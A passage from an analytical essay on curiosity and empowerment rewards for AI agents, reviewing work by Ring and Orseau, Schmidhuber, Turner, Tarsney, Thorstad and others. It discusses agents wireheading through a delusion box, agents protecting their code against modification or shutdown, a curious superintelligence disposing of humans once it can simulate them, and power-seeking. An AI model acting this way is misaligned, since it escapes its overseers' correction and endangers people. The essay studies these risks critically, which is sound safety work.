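- A reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It does so at the latest when its probability that the box works exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
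- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, programs the box to show observations that meet the condition.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, makes the box produce a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It won't use the box consistently.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program and already knows what it will see. Once it is sure that the box exists, the programmed output rules out no more possible worlds. The agent can still learn from the world outside, and using the box would block that information. An agent that maximises information gain also has little to gain from the box, because the output it programmed is equally likely in every world that contains the box.

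It doesn't apply to every curiosity reward. An agent with a count bonus could program the box to show a different number at every step and collect the full bonus each time.

The knowledge-seeking agent declines the box, but it can still be drawn to noise. Like the entropy-seeking agent described earlier, it prefers improbable histories, so it might spend its life tossing coins.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so the only danger is that something will change the agent. The prediction-seeking agent prefers to blind itself but has to watch the world to avoid danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only because it needs to stay intelligent to keep learning.

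Ring and Orseau conclude from these informal arguments that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard defends his alternative, a goal defined over the agent's model of the environment, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He grants that it requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

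Ring and Orseau's argument shows at most that a knowledge-seeking agent would stay interested in the real world, not that it would treat the people in it well. An agent that protects its code to keep learning would also have a reason to resist people who wanted to change that code.

### A machine for manufacturing discoveries

There is an older dispute about whether compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of curiosity, would be a safe goal. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) links it to art, science, music and jokes, and he presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). According to critics, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would motivate the AI to do science and create art.

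Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected from the audience that an AI could satisfy this goal with a machine that encrypts simple data and then reveals the key. Suppose the machine chooses a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt a string of a million ones. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the machine reveals the key, the AI can replace the encrypted data with the key and a short program that reproduces it, which together might take 2,000 bits. The AI has made about 998,000 bits of compression progress, and it can start again with a new key.

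Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits a similar objection to Rayhawk and concludes that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition are not interesting to humans.

The objection depends on the AI having limited computing power. With unlimited power, the AI could find the key by trying all the possibilities, so it would gain nothing when the machine revealed the key later. But Viteri and colleagues show that compression progress can go wrong even for such an AI. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown fact about the world, and the other shows the result of a coin toss. The machine then repeats its first output forever. Both buttons produce equally regular data, so a compressor without information about which button is informative can't favour that button. For any such compressor, there is a version of the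 machine in which a policy with the highest possible score presses the useless button. Viteri and colleagues don't settle what happens if the compressor is given information beforehand about which worlds are possible.

Information gain holds up better against Yudkowsky's objection. Once an agent knows how the encryption machine works, another random key teaches it nothing about how the world works. But the designer has to define "how the world works" carefully. If every new key counts as an unknown fact about the world, the agent gains 256 bits from each one.

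### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk made a different argument for curiosity when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He suggested that the safest AI might be a "maximally curious" one, because a superintelligence would find a world with humans much more interesting than one without them. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. He also preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI directly, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

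The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. He argued that even an AI that found people interesting might keep them in tanks, or make half of them suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest once it had learned enough about them. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations, many of them crude.

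Alexander adds that whatever maximises a formal definition of curiosity may be very boring to people. If the AI valued complexity in the technical sense, it might prefer random noise to humans. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. He would rather build an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

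Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, objects more briefly in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity. He calls the point a digression and doesn't argue for it.

The formal results support Alexander when the reward is surprise or novelty. In the alarm example, both rewards are higher for a random display than for an informative answer. People may be less predictable than moon rocks, but noise is easier to produce. If watching a person gave an AI 100 bits of surprise per second, a chip that generated a million random bits per second would give it far more reward.

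Musk's argument is stronger if the AI values information gain. Noise with known statistics would then give it no reward, while humans and their societies might take a long time to understand. Destroying them too early would destroy information the AI couldn't get elsewhere, so an AI that planned well would have a reason to keep them alive for as long as it expected to learn more that way. The emptied solar system is also less of a concern, because wiping out matter doesn't reveal the laws that govern it.

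However, this protection is temporary and doesn't extend to people's welfare. On average, the total information the AI can gain about people can't exceed its initial uncertainty about them, so its reason to keep them shrinks as it learns. If it discounts the future, it also prefers faster methods of study, which may be harmful. In the alarm example, discounting makes the agent inspect, even though inspecting turns off the display for good.

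By Viteri and colleagues' test for good exploration, an inspecting agent loses nothing by turning off the display, because its record is enough to simulate what the display would have shown. They don't discuss people, but by the same test, an AI that could accurately simulate people from its records would lose nothing by getting rid of them. Alexander's scenario is similar, except that his AI would settle for many crude simulations.

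Soares's claim about efficiency remains unproven, since none of these results compares the resources needed to study people with those needed to study anything else. But information gain rewards a bit of information about people the same as a bit about moon rocks. It would give an AI no reason to spare people once the resources they need to stay alive could yield more information elsewhere.

### Recent versions of the two positions

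Schmidhuber still works on compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a way to predict which tasks or data will lead to further progress. They say the difficulty of identifying these in advance is a bottleneck in building AI systems that improve themselves. This is narrower than the claim that curiosity would be a good final goal.

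Musk may now put less weight on human survival. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's summary, not a quotation, but if it is accurate, Musk's position no longer depends on a curious AI wanting to keep people alive.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an advanced AI probably wouldn't value curiosity for its own sake. An AI needs to investigate things to achieve its goals, but it could decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be. It might poke at a discoloured patch of ground whenever that took little effort, because such patches have sometimes turned out to matter, without enjoying the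 search. The supplement presents this kind of calculation as the most likely outcome but not a certain one, and says that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake.

Its example is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. The AI might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never making the same one twice. It would look extremely curious to an observer. Once new recipes stopped bringing noticeable improvements, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

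## Whether these rewards make an agent keep its options open

An agent is *option-seeking* if it prefers actions that keep more future states or histories reachable. Alex Turner has proved some general results about when perfect maximisers are option-seeking. The results depend on the goal domain, meaning whether the agent's goal ranks states, observation histories or action-observation histories.

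### Four pixels and three moves

In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. After any other first move, it keeps control of the image.

For example, an agent might have three moves on a four-pixel image and be choosing between pixel 1 and pixel 2 for its first move. After pixel 1, only one sequence of images can follow. After pixel 2, the agent has two more moves with four choices each, so 16 different sequences can follow.

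A goal over observation histories gives each of these 17 sequences a number, and a perfect maximiser aims for the sequence with the highest number. If the numbers are all different and we shuffle them, the death sequence gets the highest number one time in 17, and the agent flips pixel 2 the other 16 times.

For state-based rewards, Turner assumes that the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward per step, so only the final state matters. Death leads to one final state, while after pixel 2 the agent can end up with any of 7 images, so 7 out of 8 shuffled rewards favour pixel 2.

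A goal over action-observation histories can also assign different values to sequences that have the same observations but different actions. A dead agent can still choose pixels in 16 ways, although its choices have no effect. There are also 16 ways to choose after pixel 2, so half of the shuffled goals favour each move.

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share favouring pixel 2 | Share with 50 moves |
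|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 16 | 16/17 | All but 1 in $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| States | 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 8/9 |
| Action-observation histories | 16 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(Turner gives 16/17 for states with 50 moves. But the agent flips exactly one pixel per move, so only half of the 16 possible images can come last.)

Perfect maximisers therefore have a strong tendency to keep their options open when their goals are defined over observation histories, a moderate tendency when their rewards depend on states, and none when their goals are defined over action-observation histories. In the last case, the best behaviour for a randomly chosen goal looks like random twitching.

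### What "most goals" means

The shuffled goals are *permuted variants* of the original. Each variant uses the same numbers but assigns them to different outcomes. Suppose there is one way to die and two ways to live, and a goal assigns them the numbers 5, 3 and 1. There are six ways to assign these numbers, and dying gets the 5 in two of them, so four of the six variants favour living. The count would be the same with 100, 2 and 1.

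This result counts goals without assigning them probabilities. To conclude that an agent will *probably* keep its options open, we have to assume something like every goal being as likely as each of its permuted variants. That's a poor description of how designers choose rewards. A reward of 1 for being in room 5 follows a simple rule, but most reorderings of a long table of rewards follow no rule, and nobody would think of using them.

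Turner and colleagues suggest that their 2021 theorems could help when we don't know the exact form of an agent's intrinsic motivation, and they cite Pathak and colleagues' work on curiosity as an example. But the theorems assume that each state has a fixed reward, while a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns.

Turner's results for histories don't settle whether a count bonus makes an agent keep its options open either. The bonus depends on the sequence of observations, so it is a goal over observation histories, where the pull towards keeping options open is strongest. The designer can also add the visit counts to the state, which makes the bonus a state-based reward. If the state includes the agent's whole history of actions and observations, the bonus belongs to the domain with no pull at all. The agent behaves the same way under all three descriptions, which differ only in the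 set of permuted variants we compare the bonus with. Because the bonus is a single goal with a known formula, we can work out directly what it favours.

### Twenty-five rooms or one

Suppose an agent receives only the novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for its $N$th visit to a room. If it spends $T$ steps in one room, it earns

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt T} \approx 2\sqrt{T}.$$

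If it can move freely between $m$ rooms, it does best by visiting them equally often, because each further visit to the same room is worth less. That means $T/m$ visits to each room and a total of about

$$m \times 2\sqrt{T/m} = 2\sqrt{mT}.$$

Having $m$ times as many rooms therefore multiplies the reward by about $\sqrt m$.

The approximation is accurate only when each room gets many visits. For $T = 100$, the exact total is 18.6 for one room and 69.6 for 25 rooms, while the formula gives 20 and 100. The exact ratio is therefore 3.7 instead of 5. With 10,000 steps, the exact totals are about 199 and 964, and the ratio rises to 4.9.

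The difference in total reward grows with time, but the difference per step shrinks, from 0.51 over 100 steps to 0.077 over 10,000. If the single room also gave a task reward of 0.1 per step, an agent with 100 steps would still choose the 25 rooms, but one with 10,000 would choose the single room.

Changing the sign of the bonus reverses the preference. An agent that is penalized $1/\sqrt N$ for each visit loses 18.6 in the single room and 69.6 if it divides its time equally between 25, so it has a reason to shut itself in. This agent's goal also ranks observation histories, so the preference for more rooms comes from the bonus's formula, not from its being defined over histories.

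If the bonus counts pairs of states and actions, the agent has a weaker incentive to keep its options open. Over 100 steps in a locked room with five useless buttons, it can press each button 20 times and earn 38. In a 5 × 5 grid of rooms with five possible moves, it can do something new at every step and earn 100, only 2.6 times as much. This is a milder form of Turner's result that, when goals also rank actions, there can be as much variety in death as in life.

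The novelty bonus also doesn't reward having a choice by itself. An agent with no control over its movement would earn the same 69.6 if it were carried through all 25 rooms and kept in each for four steps. Options help a novelty-seeking agent only by letting it reach rooms it has rarely visited.

### A hall and a cell

To compare the rewards, suppose an agent has to choose permanently between a hall and a cell. The hall is a 5 × 5 grid of rooms with one key, which could be in any of eight rooms. The cell is a single room where the agent's actions do nothing and a television shows one of ten channels at random. The agent knows everything about both places except where the key is.

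The table shows the most reward the agent can expect to earn in 100 steps, without discounting. In the "familiar" column, the agent has already found the key and visited each room of the hall 10,000 times.

| Reward | New hall | Familiar hall | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus for rooms | 69.6 | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| Surprise (bits) | 3 | 0 | 332 |
| Information gain (bits) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step empowerment (bits) | 232 | 232 | 0 |

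The novelty-seeking agent chooses the hall when it's new and the cell when the hall is familiar, although the hall still has 25 rooms. If it could start in the familiar hall and move to the cell at any time, it would do best to move at once if it had 10,000 steps or fewer left. With more, it should spend time in the hall first and save the cell for the end. An agent that plans ahead without discounting thus puts off the irreversible move but eventually makes it, and discounting makes the agent less willing to wait.

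The result also depends on what the bonus counts. If it counted pictures instead of rooms, the agent would earn about 50 in the cell from the ten channels, still less than in the new hall. It would earn 100 from static that never showed the same picture twice.

An agent rewarded for prediction error, here measured as surprise, chooses the cell in both cases and gives up the whole hall for a source of noise. It still has a reason to keep itself and the television running, so it isn't indifferent to being shut down. Turner and colleagues cite the Atari experiments as a case where avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity, but in those experiments death returned the agent to a familiar start, not to a noisy television.

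The information-seeking agent prefers the hall until it has found the key. After that, it can't get any more reward anywhere, so it loses nothing by going to the cell or being switched off. It would take much longer to run out of things to learn in a richer world, but it has a reason to keep its options open only while it can still learn something from them.

Only the empowerment-seeking agent always chooses the hall, because it is rewarded for the options themselves. For the same reason, it will refuse even an excellent opportunity if taking it would leave it with permanently fewer options, whereas an agent that keeps its options open for the sake of a task will eventually pick one.

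### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises an ordinary task reward, also maximises a form of empowerment. If so, highly capable agents would seek control for its own sake, whatever their task.

Their argument uses Self-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Instead of searching through every possible future, Self-AIXI predicts its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. Hayashi and Takahashi compare this mixture with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and arrive at

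$$\mathcal{E} = \max_q \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\Big] + \mathcal{I}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the true empowerment over the next few actions. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the mixture is from the optimal policy and is zero when the two are the same. The distribution $q$ is used to infer the agent's actions from their results, as in the variational methods described earlier, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting estimate, called "variational empowerment". As Self-AIXI learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy, the first term rises to zero, and $\mathcal{E}$ rises to $\mathcal{I}$. The paper concludes that getting better at the task also maximises empowerment, and that this leads to power-seeking.

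The last step doesn't follow, because the maximum is over the guesses, $q$, not over states or actions. Better guesses raise the estimate towards the true value but don't change the true value. In the corner of the grid, an untrained network estimates the agent's empowerment at zero and a trained network estimates it at 1.58 bits, but the agent hasn't moved. In the cell, the agent would have no control over anything even if the estimate were perfect.

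A simple case shows that the broad conclusion is false. If AIXI knows the five-room corridor and gets its only reward in room 5, it goes there and stays, even though its empowerment is 1 bit in room 5 and would be 1.58 bits in room 3. Hayashi and Takahashi say that their agent eventually performs as well as AIXI, so it must give up empowerment here too.

Hayashi and Takahashi's formula also has problems. The "resulting state" in their definition of empowerment is a history, which includes the agent's actions. Taken literally, the result then always reveals what the agent did, so five useless buttons would provide 2.32 bits of empowerment per step. The pull towards options disappears for the same reason when goals are defined over action-observation histories. The derivation also replaces guesses about past actions with policies for choosing the next ones, although these are different things.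 Finally, Hayashi and Takahashi call the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term an existing part of Self-AIXI, but they also say that the original version is the special case in which the term has a weight of zero.

In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a region where it has many options and one where it has few, with the same short-term reward in both. According to the paper, an agent interested only in the task might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the first. But AIXI plans ahead, so it would also choose the first region, for instrumental reasons, if the extra options were likely to bring more reward later. To get an agent that values options for their own sake, a designer would have to add a true empowerment reward. The paper contains no experiments suggesting that such a reward emerges by itself.

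### Exploring until something goes wrong

A proof in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points in nearly the opposite direction: an agent that explores thoroughly enough ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

Their theorem is about agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore meets the standard easily, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

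Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem also assumes that the agent's expected future reward does not approach 1 in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent can never rule out that something it hasn't tried recently now leads to almost perfect rewards. Since its current rewards are lower than that, it has to keep trying everything.
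2. Suppose that recognisable opportunities to cause some event keep coming up, and that each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of success.
3. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the event has happened with a probability of 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.
4. The only alternative is that the opportunities stop coming up.

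If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second case "incapacitated" because an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous to itself has lost much of what it could do in the real world.

Much reinforcement learning research avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other, so no choice closes off an option forever. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely.

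Their results cover all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including two that explore by seeking information gain, BayesExp and Inq. This is consistent with Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's proof that a purely information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because BayesExp and Inq have to approach the best possible task reward in every environment, so they can't avoid trying actions that might be traps. A purely information-seeking agent can avoid such an action if trying it would lose more information than it gained.

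However, the agent may still risk being trapped once it has nothing else to learn. Suppose it needs three weighings to find which of eight boxes holds the key, and each weighing is worth 1 bit. There is also a door that has a 50% chance of locking the agent in an empty room forever. Trying the door is worth 1 bit too, because the agent finds out whether it's a trap. The best plan is to do the weighings first, since being trapped would prevent them. Once the agent has found the key, only the door can give it more information, so it tries the door.

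Hayashi and Takahashi write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it initially gave a positive probability. If that were true in the strong sense, Cohen and colleagues' theorem would apply to AIXI. Under the No Heaven assumption, AIXI would then end up destroyed or incapacitated, so we could hardly count on it to keep as many options open as possible.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than the mentor and the earlier agents. However, its guarantee is weaker, because Mentee might never discover something valuable that its mentor would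 never try.

### How much such theorems predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that general theorems can predict that an agent will seek power. He considers an agent with a random utility function over final outcomes. The function can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes).

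If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney points out that free information never shrinks the range, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An information-seeking agent may therefore gain power even though its reward gives no weight to power.

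But most pairs of options aren't this easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. With option B, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
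|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to promote the best. The options alone don't determine which gives more power. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. It is harder to predict when many agents compete and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

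Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents also care about their own actions. He suspects that they would be as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it, and so would still favour power on balance. This is compatible with Turner's finding that the tendency to favour power disappears for goals over action-observation histories, because those goals can rank complete histories in any order, whereas Tarsney's agents still care about outcomes.

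Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He agrees that power would help with many goals, but points out that money would help him too and he still wouldn't rob a bank. He argues that anyone claiming AI is likely to disempower humanity must show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He makes three objections to using the 2021 theorems to show this.

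First, the theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown, and it takes a further argument to show that an agent would take control from people. Getting rid of people might even close off options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney similarly notes that power isn't always a contest. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He adds that power probably does become a contest, at least in part, when agents want different things and won't give way.

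Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most permuted rewards favour going there, so the danger would be easy to fix. But if a clever agent would see that these states are much the same, then the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state also fails.

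The rewards discussed here would lead agents to different choices in this dilemma. With 1,000 states in Dreamland, a novelty-seeking agent could earn 100 in 100 steps, compared with 69.6 in the new hall. An agent maximising one-step empowerment would have about 10 bits per step instead of 2.32. Both agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, unless the designer's method of counting treated all the sheep as the same state. An agent seeking surprise or information would earn no reward there, because it could already predict everything in Dreamland.

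The third objection is that permuted variants of an agent's values are weak evidence about the agent. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts produces a variant that prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more variants that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

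Tarsney, responding to an earlier paper by Thorstad, has a partial answer. He uses random utility functions to represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, not how training produces them, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He and Thorstad therefore agree that a prediction about real agents needs evidence about which goals they end up with.

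The third objection is decisive against applying the theorems to a perfect maximiser of a known reward, because its designer can calculate what that reward favours, as with the hall and the cell. It isn't decisive for a trained policy, whose goal may differ from the reward used to train it, as Turner has since stressed.

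## Rewarding an assistant for a person's options

An agent that maximises its own empowerment collects options for itself. For example, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents learned to build a house in the game *Crafter*. A designer can instead reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what the person wants, because it tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach.

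### Opening doors and blocking corridors

The formula is the same as before, except that the actions are now the person's:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{person}}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A^{\text{person}}_1,\dots,A^{\text{person}}_n;\; S_n \mid s,\, \pi_{\text{assistant}}).$$

Here $S_n$ is where the person ends up after $n$ actions. The assistant's policy $\pi_{\text{assistant}}$ affects what those actions lead to, and training adjusts this policy to increase the result.

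Suppose a person in room 3 of the five-room corridor has two moves.

| What the assistant does | Rooms the person can reach | Person's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Stands in room 4 and blocks the way | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Unlocks a storeroom next to room 3 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The assistant will unlock the storeroom without knowing whether the person needs anything from it. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal might conclude that the person was heading for room 1 and so have no reason to stay out of room 4.

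Recent experiments mostly use effective empowerment instead, which counts only the actions the person takes. Someone who always walks to room 1 scores zero whether or not the storeroom is open, so the assistant has to observe or simulate varied behaviour.

### Completing only the predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such an assistant may start well but then make a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop at the next real decision.

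Let $\ell$ be the next token that the person would write and $\ell^+$ the future text. The person's effective empowerment is at most the entropy of that token:

$$I(\ell;\, \ell^+ \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(\ell \mid \text{text so far}).$$

If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low and writing it gives the person little influence, so the assistant might as well write it. Ellis and colleagues prepare their training examples as follows.

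1. They take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. A language model that can't see the programming problem computes how likely the text after the cut is.
3. They keep the longest continuation for which $-\log_2(\text{probability})$ stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. They train the assistant to suggest that continuation.

For example, suppose the four tokens after the cut have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Multiplying them in order gives the probability of the continuation after each token, which is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With $\eta = 0.32$, this probability has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

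The theory only determines which text the assistant learns to complete, and the assistant never receives a reward for empowerment. The language model Gemma-3-27B, rather than people, wrote the text as solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Ellis and colleagues didn't check whether the solutions were correct.

A larger language model played the programmer in tests of three small assistants. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The alternatives were untrained assistants and assistants trained on continuations of a fixed or random length. The table gives the percentage of 554 problems solved.

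| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

The new method, Empower, came first every time, although one of its leads was only about one standard error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, which doesn't match the full results. Only one pairing of assistant and programmer improved by that much. The average improvement over training on 20-token continuations was about 98% with Llama as the programmer and 117% with Gemma. The results don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show whether any of these assistants was better than having no assistant.

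Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was a Llama assistant trained with a looser threshold of $\eta = 4$. The other was the untrained model with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
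| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015 in what appears to be a one-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants may simply have liked fewer and shorter suggestions. Testing whether stopping at decision points matters would have required a third assistant that made equally few and short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points.

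### Control over things that don't matter

A choice can be hard to predict without being important. A variable's name recurs throughout a program, so the choice of name carries information about the later text, but the programmer may not care what the name is.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares three measures and shows that rewarding an assistant for a person's options can badly mislead it.

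- *Empowerment*, in their version, lets the person react to events along the way and counts the whole path instead of only the final state.
- *Individual power* depends on a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal $g$, let $C(g)$ be the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, possibly discounted for delay. Individual power is $\log_2 \sum_g C(g)^\zeta$, where a larger $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably.
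- *Goal revelation* is the information that an observer would gain about the person's goal by watching what happens.

Suppose a person has one of four goals and three time steps to reach it. The assistant can make a board of seven switches work or let the person reach the goals, but not both. None of the goals involves the switches.

| The assistant enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
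|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or none at each step, which gives $8^3$ possible paths, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four at any of three steps, or none, which gives 13 paths. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore enables the switches and makes every goal unreachable.

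Goal revelation gives the right answer here but fails in another case. Suppose a person has two possible goals and two buttons, and each button works 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can tell what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it.

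Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of revelation, and that revelation cannot exceed empowerment. The two examples show that high empowerment does not guarantee high revelation, and that high revelation does not guarantee high individual power. A designer who wants to know that people can reach their goals therefore has to measure whether they reach them.

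Goal revelation is still useful for monitoring a system after release. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on it from how often people get what they were trying to get and how many of the listed goals an interaction satisfies on average. A company could estimate both from logs, as long as it knows which goal each user was pursuing. Suppose there are eight goals, people succeed 90% of the time, and an interaction satisfies two goals on average. Chance alone would give a success rate of 25%, and revelation must be at least 1.37 bits. If the success rate fell to 50%, the limit would drop to 0.21 bits. At 0% it would rise to 0.42 bits, because consistently getting the wrong result also reveals what someone wanted. A designer therefore has to check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the limit as a reward, because a system rewarded on this measurement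 would corrupt it.

Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state in only 58% of 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, drafted the paper and did the derivations under the direction of one of the human authors.

### When fewer options are better

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed basing an assistant's reward on individual power. They tested this on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the space. The assistant, a robot, didn't know the person's goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

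They also consider people who have too many options to choose well. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to press the button they want as any one of the others. With $\zeta = 2$, their power depends on the number of buttons as follows.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits |

The assistant would offer nine buttons, while one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. Nine still seems too many, because the person would press the wrong button 44% of the time. With $\zeta = 4$, the assistant would offer three.

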